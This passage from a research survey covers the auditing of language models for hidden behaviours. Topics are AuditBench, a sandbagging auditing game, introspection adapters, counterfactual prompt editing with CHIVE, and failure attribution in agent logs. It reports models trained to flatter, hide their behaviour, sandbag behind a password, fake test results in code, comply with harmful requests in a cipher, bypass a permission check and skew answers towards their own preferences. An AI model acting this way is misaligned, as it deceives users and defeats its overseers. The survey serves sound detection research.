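A single planted defect can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. All started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a language model with public weights. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show in almost any conversation, while others need a trigger. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and normal feedback to everyone else. Another is sceptical of AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific legislation. A third, given programming problems that can't be solved, writes the expected test results into the code and presents it as a complete solution.

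The researchers made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. One way of planting the behaviour, transcript training, used 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other, document training, used 40,000 invented documents reporting that testers had observed the behaviour in a fictional assistant, PRISM-4. When the model is told that it is PRISM-4, it acts as the documents describe.

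Many of these models admitted the behaviour. In March 2026 Sheshadri and colleagues reported confession rates on test prompts of about 9% after transcript training and 51% after document training. To make the audit harder, they trained one version of each model on conversations in which the assistant doesn't reveal the behaviour. They trained the other version with a method called KTO, which also showed the model confessions marked as bad examples. After KTO the confession rates were about 1% and 2%, respectively.

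The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones now outperform. It is told to find the planted behaviour, and it can always chat with the model under audit and set that model's instructions. The researchers gave it either no other tools or one of 12 extra tools, for a total of 13 configurations. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), the agent must give ten guesses. A second language model counts the run as a success if any guess matches the true behaviour. Each configuration gets 16 runs on each of the 56 models, or 896 runs.

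Four of the tools are black-box:

- Prefilling lets the agent write the first words of the model's reply.
- User sampling makes the model write the user's message instead of the assistant's.
- Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue a piece of plain text.
- Petri, a separate automated auditor, supplies transcripts of its own conversations with the model.

Five more tools are white-box, including sparse autoencoders. The last three are versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and the agent gets all the replies.

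| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs, all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering the network towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The best tool, text completion with a helper, gets most of its advantage from the models trained on documents. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of those models, but averaged only about 31% on the two groups trained on transcripts. This is probably because a model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4's secret will produce more of them when it continues plain text. The tool may therefore recover the material used to plant the defect more than the defect itself, and a model with an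 accidental defect would not normally have been trained on 40,000 documents describing it.

White-box tools helped only on the document-trained models without KTO, which were also the easiest to audit. They raised the average success rate on those models from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%, or about 15 more successes in 224 runs. The rate stayed at about 34% on the transcript-trained models without KTO. It fell on the KTO models, by 3.5 percentage points for document training and 3.8 for transcript training.

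How a model was trained often affected success more than the choice of tool did. Averaged over tools, success was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which were trained on transcripts and with KTO. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The scoring is generous because a successful run can include nine wrong guesses, and a developer would have to test all ten guesses to find the right one. It is also harsh because Llama has quirks that were not planted, and an agent that reported only those would fail even if everything it said about the model was true.

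### Evidence that agents don't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by running it on a fixed set of prompts and having a language model judge whether the output pointed to the true behaviour. Several tools that did well on this test gave the agent little or no help. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to three causes.

Agents often don't use a good tool when they have one. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. Text completion with a helper model reliably reveals behaviours that the agent found in only about 15% of its runs with the plain version. Agents also used prefilling badly, often making the model begin with words it would probably have produced anyway. The helper model avoids both problems by generating many varied prompts, so the agent doesn't have to think of them.

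A noisy tool can also draw the agent away from a method that was working. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of those with summaries used their questions to follow up leads from them, such as self-preservation. They found the animal welfare behaviour, in which the model withholds information from users who might harm animals, in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. They were better at finding the model's habit of deferring to mistaken users, which they found in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17. Steering towards honesty had a worse effect, because the steered models' answers often included false confessions, which the agent then investigated.

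The remaining cause is that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than thinking of the behaviour. For the model that writes test results into its code, the autoencoder showed a feature labelled as relating to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was close to the answer, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Petri's summaries of another model directly described how it grew more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agents attributed this to sycophancy.

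In one case the autoencoder did help. On one of the document-trained models, the agent found the scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder. The tool showed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which gave the agent a topic. The agent then asked ordinary questions about AI policy until it saw that the model objected to regulation of AI but not of other things. Three other tools did even better on this model. Prefilling and text completion with a helper each succeeded in 15 runs, and an activation oracle succeeded in 14. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words.

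Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. Until then, good results from testing a tool on its own are weak evidence that it will help an audit.

### Newer tools on the same models

Some of the white-box tools may have done badly because of how they were built. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a new honesty-steering tool that uses better examples to find the direction in the network's activity that corresponds to honesty, and applies that direction differently. With this tool, an investigator agent found the behaviour in about 83% to 91% of runs on the document-trained models, compared with 35% to 39% with the original tool, which had made the agent worse. These results cover only the document-trained models, and the transcript-trained ones are harder.

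Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Introspection Adapters*) trained models to report their own behaviour. They planted known behaviours in about 600 copies of Llama, then trained one adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes any of these copies describe its planted behaviour. They then attached the same adapter to the AuditBench models, which it had never been trained on. An agent with this tool succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool in their comparison. The real lead may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues have since repaired and retrained some of the AuditBench models, and their best tool now reaches 58.0%.

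An auditor who already suspects a particular behaviour can use a different test. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour but let only a small random share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere needs only a small change to show it everywhere, while a model without it has to learn it from scratch and mostly fails. If all the weights can change, both models learn the behaviour and the test can't tell them apart.

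In their first experiment, Kane and colleagues built five models that misbehave only when told that nobody will review their answers, and five matching models that never do. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the two kinds, but training 5% of the weights distinguished them for all five behaviours. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the unaltered model they were made from, even though the training examples were only related to the planted behaviour. Kane and colleagues had picked those seven because those models showed the planted behaviour clearly. The researchers haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit, and it can only test a suspicion the auditor already has.

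### An auditing game with innocent models

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the agent knows it, so the success rates don't measure how often an auditor would report a defect in a sound model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. It matters to audits because developers use test results to decide how many safeguards a model needs, and a sandbagging model would get too few.

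A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Each sandbagging model performed normally when given a secret password, so the red team could prove that the model had the ability. The rules required the password to raise the model's score by at least ten percentage points on at least one task. The red team could also give any model harmless oddities, and one of the three benign models sometimes switched languages while reasoning. A blue team had to judge which models were sandbagging and on which tasks. It had the models' weights, their test results, and a weaker model that it knew to be benign.

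In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three benign models, and the only model it declared fit to deploy was sandbagging on most of its tests. One of the benign models was a copy of the trusted model, padded with layers that did nothing. The blue team had expected a model that large to do better, and gave it a 95% chance of sandbagging.

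In the second phase, the blue team got 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. It classified two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than the 2.5 expected from coin tosses. It caught the sandbagger it had missed and cleared one benign model, but reversed its correct verdict on the other sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues think the blue team probably overstated its confidence, because winning required at least 90% confidence on every sandbagger. In an earlier trial game with simpler models, the blue team had caught one of two sandbaggers with no false alarms.

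Probes gave mixed results. The blue team trained them to distinguish the network's activity when it plays an honest character from when it plays a dishonest one. The sandbagger that the team missed in the first phase had clearly raised scores on many tasks, more consistently than any other model. But harmless verbal habits also triggered the probes in two models, one of them benign. Another benign model looked suspicious because the team had compared its scores with those from a small set of ordinary conversations, and the effect vanished when the researchers later used a larger set. On the second sandbagger, one probe failed the team's own checks, and the team rightly discarded it. Because so many signals conflicted, the blue team gave probes little weight even where they were right.

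Removing the underperformance was easier than detecting it. The blue team trained a model on one correct worked answer to a test question, then reran the test. This brought the first sandbagger up to its full ability, which is how the team caught it. Training the second on answers from other tasks made no difference, and the team ran out of time to try the relevant task, a set of hacking exercises. The researchers later confirmed that training on an answer from that task would have exposed the model.

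Sound models improved too, which makes detection difficult. One benign model gained ten points on a set of hard science questions, and the trusted model gained ten on a set of reasoning tasks. A rise in the score therefore doesn't prove that the model was holding back. The second sandbagger gained about 35 points on the hacking exercises, although the password added only 13, so the size of a rise can also mislead. Hase and colleagues' editing experiments similarly showed that a change can work without revealing where the fault was.

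A developer who only wants an accurate score can give every model this training before the test, without knowing which ones are sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for the short term. They warn that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for reasons of their own, and that good worked answers may not exist for open-ended tasks such as research. They also can't estimate how often any method works, because they had only one blue team and ten models, including those in the trial game.

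Shenoy and colleagues later tried their introspection adapter on the two sandbaggers. The models described some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. The adapter found a signal where other methods had found little, but its false alarm rate is too high for a verdict on a single model. It also didn't get the models to describe their own particular form of sandbagging.

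### What a correct answer locates

A successful AuditBench run produces a description of a behaviour. Some descriptions include the trigger, such as "gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers", and a user or deployer could act on these immediately. Others, such as "flatters the user", are closer to summaries of many failing cases. Neither kind identifies the computation that produces the behaviour or the training data that introduced it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which studies behaviour that nobody planted, makes the same distinction, counting a claim as an explanation only if it is about behaviour and can be tested by editing the prompt.

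The distinction matters for repairs because one cause can produce many behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues attached their adapter to a copy of the model from Anthropic's 2025 game. That model has 52 behaviours that all serve to raise its score from the reward model. In 100 answers with the adapter, it reported 16 of them, compared with two without the adapter, but it never reported the aim that connects them. A developer who trained away those 16 behaviours could leave the other 36 in place, along with the aim behind them all.

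An adapter can also reveal a behaviour without revealing its trigger. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher and to behave normally otherwise. Their method identified the willingness to comply in 57.8% of runs but did not identify the cipher. A developer would learn that something had disabled the model's refusals, but might then test the model with ordinary text and find nothing wrong.

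Researchers who plant a defect know its origin, so they could ask auditors to find the origin as well as the behaviour. Anthropic's 2025 game let teams analyse training data, but AuditBench scores only the description of the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues traced only one fault to its origin, and they had introduced that fault by accident. They had a language model scan 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for behaviour that nobody had planted. In 2,240 of them, about a fifth, the model under audit continued past the end of its reply and wrote the user's next message. All but five of those transcripts came from models trained with KTO.

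The cause was a bug in the KTO training data. On average, 11.2% of the examples had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been, which taught the models to write users' messages. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments. They tested the repair by collecting 200 responses to each of 20 prompts from the worst-affected model. The share with an invented user message fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the few that remained were false alarms. Three retrained models that they checked for other damage kept 95.4% of Llama's ability to follow instructions but sometimes made up facts about PRISM-4.

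This investigation traced a failing case to its origin and tested a repair, which none of the scored runs did. That depended on access to the training data and to records of how each model was trained. An outside auditor with only the weights could have described the invented messages but would have had to guess at the bug.

### Whether planted defects are easier to find

Planted defects are a useful test only if they are about as hard to find as natural ones. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) give a strong reason to doubt that they are. They ran a model before and after the planting on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text unrelated to the planted behaviour, and averaged the difference in its internal activity over the first few tokens. When they added this difference to the altered model's activity while it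 answered unrelated questions, it wrote text much like the data used for planting. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking began a piece on the science of cakes when asked for a joke.

An agent with this information worked out the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only ask questions, even with ten times as many questions. Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, the network does slightly better by always being biased towards cakes. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left few traces or none. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* provides similar evidence, since it isolates planted behaviours by keeping only the single strongest direction in the change to the weights. Planted defects are often compact, as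 backdoors are, and the auditor in these experiments has a clean copy of the model for comparison.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces in Minder and colleagues' experiments, though in some models it also weakened the planted facts. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that this worked less reliably. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models by seven methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in unrelated text made the quirk harder to find in two and easier in two, and made little difference in four.

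The planting method still had a large effect. Activation oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The figure was 10.8% when the researchers instead worked the quirk into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise, and 16.3% when a model learned the quirk from another model's answers. The rankings of the planting methods also changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model, so a tool's score on one set of planted defects is a poor guide to its score on another. All of these models had only about a billion parameters, and larger ones may differ.

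Planting a defect can also make an audit harder. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, show that the training used to plant a defect often damages a model's other abilities. In one published set, models trained to answer a buying decision with only yes or no could no longer give an auditor reasons for their answers. Wang and colleagues also re-examined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The better a model had kept its general knowledge, the more clearly its quirk showed up in the logit lens, a tool that translates a network's intermediate activity into words (the correlation was 0.76). A planted defect may therefore be easy to find because the planting left traces, or hard to find because it damaged the model.

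The same doubt applies to sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues' red team trained models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it. A model that decided on its own to underperform might have to work out when and how, and an auditor could perhaps read that reasoning. Such a model might also adapt to the auditor's methods, which a model with a fixed rule can't do.

A few experiments come closer to natural faults. Shenoy and colleagues compared behaviours planted after they made the adapter with the same behaviours already present in the model they built it on. With the adapter attached, the models reported the behaviours planted later in 22% and 26% of answers, but those already present in only 8% and 10%. A fault from a model's original training would also be present before the adapter was made.

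Kane and colleagues' test also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted, though other researchers had already found it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a public model, sometimes claims to have run code when it can't. The other researchers' extensive search had found prompts that bring this out, but none that make the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. After Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adjustable weights on examples, the false claims about code reached 64% of the level that full training produces, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero.

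## Experiments on unexpected behaviour found in ordinary use

Planted defects may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues study natural ones. Their pipeline, CHIVE, published in August 2026, searches a model's answers to ordinary prompts for odd behaviour, then edits those prompts to find the cause. It automates the counterfactual edits that the auditor of the medication assistant made by hand.

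### From an odd answer to a trigger

CHIVE has four stages:

1. Sample. The pipeline collects 30 responses from the model under study to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots.
2. Screen. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags surprising behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question that detects the behaviour in a single response.
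3. Investigate. An agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses, and has another model answer the yes/no question for each. It runs 5 to 15 of these experiments per behaviour, then writes an explanation.
4. Verify. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

One investigation costs about $1 to $2 in investigator model fees, excluding the cost of running the model under study. The yes/no question stays the same throughout, so the agent can't redefine the failure to suit its explanation. Screening took the most manual work, because written criteria alone produced dull and repetitive behaviours. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) automates this part as well, and catalogues over 1,300 unexpected patterns of behaviour.

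In one investigation, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B, a public model from Google, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), which takes a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, multiplies it by max, rounds down and adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually traced these steps correctly, but then gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. Among other edits, the agent renamed the parameters a and b, and Gemma then misstated the range in only 1 of 30.

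| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Rename max and min to upper and lower | 57% |
| Ask for bugs in the function | 43% |
| Rename them to range and offset | 20% |
| Rename only max, to a | 17% |
| Rename only min, to offset | 7% |
| Rename them to a and b | 3% |

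The trigger is a pair of names that suggest the limits of a range. Changing either name removes most of the errors. Delta debugging could have discarded the rest of the script, but it only deletes text, and this trigger shows up when the agent replaces one name with another.

A user can respond to this finding by choosing other names, and a developer gets test cases for a repair. But the edits don't show which computation inside Gemma lets the names override the arithmetic, or which training data led to this. Perhaps max and min nearly always named true limits in the code Gemma was trained on, but editing prompts can't confirm that.

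The agent's written explanation is also less reliable than the measurements. It rules out reluctance to point out bugs as a cause, although asking for bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong, so their tests use only the measured effects of the edits.

### Predicting what an edit will do

These measurements can also test interpretability tools. If a tool reveals why a model behaved as it did, someone using it should be better at predicting which edits will change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, and false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible because the agent chose to test those edits.

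They left out changes between 15 and 50 points, such as the 44-point drop from asking Gemma for bugs. If the behaviour occurs about half the time, two batches of 30 responses to the same prompt can easily differ by 13 points. A small change may therefore be due to chance, but a change of 50 points almost certainly isn't.

A predictor, itself a language model, reads the conversation and gives the probability that a claim is true. Some predictors could also make up to five requests to a tool that reads the network's activity. The three tools were an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, and a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of the activity at each word. The score, AUROC, is the chance that the predictor gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. These are the results on 1,294 claims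 about Gemma:

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript alone, and two of them made Gemini perform clearly worse. The tools also didn't help on a second model, Qwen3-8B, or with more requests per claim. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this didn't improve the results.

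They then read the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 3 claims (0.6%). Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of these 479 claims, but also for 30% of the claims where the edit had little effect. These clues added almost nothing to what the predictor could already infer from the transcript.

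The autoencoder's descriptions could also mislead the predictor. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied this name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing the default stopped the behaviour. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the descriptions mentioned famous streamers. Given the descriptions, the predictor lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32.

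### Why the tools do better on planted defects

Similar tools have sometimes helped auditors find planted defects. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because planting a defect tends to leave traces that don't belong in the conversation. For example, if a model trained to keep a word secret has a concept active that appears nowhere in the prompt, that concept is probably the secret. Gemma's error had no such trace. The names max and min were already visible in the conversation, and the tools needed to reveal that these names caused the error.

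The tasks also differ. An auditor on AuditBench has to identify the behaviour, so a tool that only suggests a topic can help. CHIVE's predictor is given the behaviour and a proposed cause, and has to judge whether the cause is right. The tools might still help by suggesting causes, but Karvonen and colleagues doubt that auditors need much help with this. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked each for five guesses at the cause. In every case, each model named the published cause in its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. However, the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so their wording may have helped the models.

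The negative result applies only to tools that read the network's activity. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that change it, such as activation patching, because using them would come close to running the experiment being predicted. They also filtered the claims to keep only those with a concrete cause, a repeatable effect and a single change to the prompt. This cut the Gemma set from 4,433 claims to 1,294, but the tools didn't help on the full set either. The requirement that the behaviour occur in at least 30% of responses is a more serious restriction for auditors, because it excludes rare failures, which are harder to study with edits because they require many more responses.

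Karvonen and colleagues also concede that nobody needs to predict an edit's effect when they can run the edit. For the kinds of behaviour in this test, running an edit requires only black-box access and gives a more reliable answer than any of the three tools. The tools matter more when no clean edit is available. In a commentary published with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers gives the example of a model that avoids serious harm only because it recognises a test. To check this with edits, an auditor would need a scenario that the model takes for real and that offers it a chance to do serious harm, which is very hard to build.

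Anthropic uses such tools in the safety reports it publishes with new models. One report stated that a model had viewed its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. Anthropic's post on *Would this change your answer?* points out that this is reassuring only if the model would have left the check alone had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate, which is a causal claim. The post recommends treating such claims as "suggestive evidence" until the tools improve. It also notes that most of these case studies don't show what someone reading only the transcript would have concluded, so it is unclear how much the tools added.

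### Causes that the model's reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but editing the prompt shows that this reasoning often omits the cause an auditor is looking for. Karvonen and colleagues ran CHIVE on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on and found a prompt that asked the model to choose two shows from a list of 14. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the agent moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses.

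Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, search for such omissions in decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes factors that might affect the decision. For each factor, the researchers create two versions of every application, one with the factor and one without, and count only the applications where the decision flips. If the factor has no effect, adding it should flip about as many decisions towards approval as away from it. They report the factor if a standard statistical test finds the imbalance too large to be chance and the model being tested cites the factor in at most 30% of the responses where the decision flipped.

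One test used pairs of loan applications that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Over 2,500 applications, the decision flipped between versions in their favour about 92 more times than it flipped against them. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. For one applicant, it called the same debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem in one version and acceptable in the other.

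CHIVE would count an effect of this size as no effect, so an auditor looking for discrimination needs many paired inputs instead of many responses to one prompt. The method depends on edits that change only one thing, which is hard to guarantee when a language model writes them. The edits sometimes produced unlikely applicants, such as a Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation, and the model under audit might react to the odd combination instead of the religion.

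In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that models' own preferences can shift their answers to factual questions. They asked models to estimate the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, revised its assumptions several times while insisting that it was being honest, and answered 36 million. Qwen models often wrote openly that they were aiming for the good cause.

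In a more realistic test, a user thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its own developer, than when it was OpenAI. Each estimate could be reasonable on its own, so the auditor has to compare many answers to both versions of the question to find the fault, as with a gap between two groups' approval rates. The comparison identifies the company's name as the trigger, but Betley and colleagues acknowledge that they are inferring the preference behind it.

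### Asking the model why

An auditor can also ask the model to explain its answer, then check the explanation by editing the input. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a simple version in which the researcher inserts one word into a story, changing "Jordan stayed late at the office" to "Jordan secretly stayed late at the office". If this changes the model's answer to a question about the story, a faithful explanation should mention the inserted word.

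Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers. They might give a model a patient's details and ask whether the patient has heart disease, and why. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a patient who differs in at most two details, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

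(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predicting models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoided taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men.

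All these cases were yes/no decisions based on short lists of facts. On CHIVE's odd behaviours, which come from longer and messier conversations, the models' explanations didn't help the predictors. Karvonen and colleagues then trained two models on the investigations' written explanations. The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but made strong predictors worse, because the models confidently named edits that often had no effect.

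Larger models may give better self-explanations. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit an input so that their own answer would change, and their success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues found steady improvement with size in one family of open models, but no clear trend among commercial ones.

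Training works better when the question is narrower. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change its behaviour. They then tested it on moral judgements in which the user had stated an opinion, a type of case absent from the training data. Before training, the model answered in every case that removing the opinion would change its verdict. Afterwards, it gave this answer in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The corresponding figures for Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts, were 67% and 12%. After the same kind of training, a much larger Qwen model recognised only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

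Such a model may have access to its own workings, or it may just have learned how models like it tend to behave. To find out which, researchers train a different model on the same data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the claims about Qwen, and it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) used the same pair of models but found that Qwen was better than Llama at predicting whether activation patching would change Qwen's answer. Mayne and colleagues found only a small advantage, with a model's own explanations scoring 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations by other models that had given the same answer.

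In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain its own answers, with a penalty that kept those answers close to the original ones. Some answers changed anyway, which left their training explanations out of date. In those cases, the model's new explanations matched its current behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on three sets of questions. Copying internal activity from one run into another also tended to shift the answer and the explanation together (the correlation was 0.89, against 0.53 for a model trained without the penalty). This suggests that answers and explanations share some computation, at least for simple questions about whether a hint changed an answer.

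*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the largest advantage. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a separate "observer" role and trained it to answer questions about the model's behaviour, partly on edits made with CHIVE's method. On tests for faults such as flattery, lying and cheating on coding tasks, the observer's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for an outside model reading the transcript and 0.796 for an activation oracle. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647, but they may have been poor monitors, since they also did worse than the outside model, which had no such training.

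In these tests, the researchers asked only whether a fault had occurred or which way an answer had shifted. They didn't check the observer's free-form answers. An auditor would need those answers to learn about a cause that nobody had thought to ask about.

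## Finding the faulty step in an AI agent's log

Editing a prompt works well when there is one prompt and one answer. But an AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, and it leaves a long log. Several agents may also pass work to one another in a single run. Ordinary software often stops with an error message at the point of failure, while an agent can carry on after a bad decision. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the consequences may become visible only many steps later.

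Failure attribution means reading the log of a failed run and identifying the agent responsible and the decisive step, where the run went wrong. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three hired experts each needed about half an hour for a log of 33 steps. Because the work is so slow for people, most research is on getting a language model to do it.

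### What makes a step decisive

The decisive step is usually defined as the earliest error that caused the failure, meaning that the run would have succeeded if the agent had done that step correctly. The log contains only the run that happened, so the analyst has to imagine the counterfactual run or rerun the system.

Suppose the medication assistant has a second agent whose only job is to check doses. The log has four steps:

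1. The model sends the tool 220 lb, but puts the unit in a field that no longer exists.
2. The tool returns 220 kg.
3. The model recommends 440 mg.
4. The checker approves the dose.

Correcting either step 1 or step 2 would have prevented the overdose. An analyst will choose step 1 if they think the model should have used the new field name, or step 2 if they think the tool should have refused a weight without a unit.

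*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Here that would be step 4, because until then the checker could still have caught the overdose. Taken literally, this definition would put nearly every decisive step at the end of the run, because a language model might notice a mistake at any time. Chen and colleagues therefore judge by each component's role, and blame a missed error on whichever component was supposed to catch it. The assistant's developer would want to know about all three steps, but under a benchmark with one correct answer per run, two of them would be counted as wrong.

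Experts disagree about real logs. Three experts each read 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had caused the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some of these disagreements are reasonable. One analyst may expect an agent to search the web first, while another may accept it starting with code. Annotators agreed more when Chen and colleagues asked for a single step. Before they settled the uncertain cases together, their agreement was 0.64 on the step and 0.72 on the agent at fault, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Accuracy in this field therefore measures agreement with a label that another expert might not have chosen.

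Sometimes no step is at fault, because the test task itself is broken. People find this easier to judge than which step went wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, human annotators of software engineering runs agreed almost perfectly (0.929 on a similar scale) on whether to blame the agent or the task. The best AI judge, which could run code in the test environment, reached 0.833. Weaker judges tended to blame the task for the agent's own failures.

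Researchers can avoid disputed labels by causing the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro* replays a successful run exactly up to some step and then injects an error, which produced 12,326 failed runs in which the faulty step is known. *AgenTracer* combines injected faults with counterfactual replay, in which the researchers change a step of a failed run and see what happens. Injected errors, like defects planted in a model, may not resemble natural ones.

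### Early results and newer models

The first benchmark, Who&When, appeared in 2025 with 184 failed runs, each labelled with the agent and step at fault. It compared three ways of using a language model to find the error. The model could read the whole log at once, go through it step by step and stop at the first decisive error, or do a binary search, repeatedly predicting which half of the remaining log contained the error.

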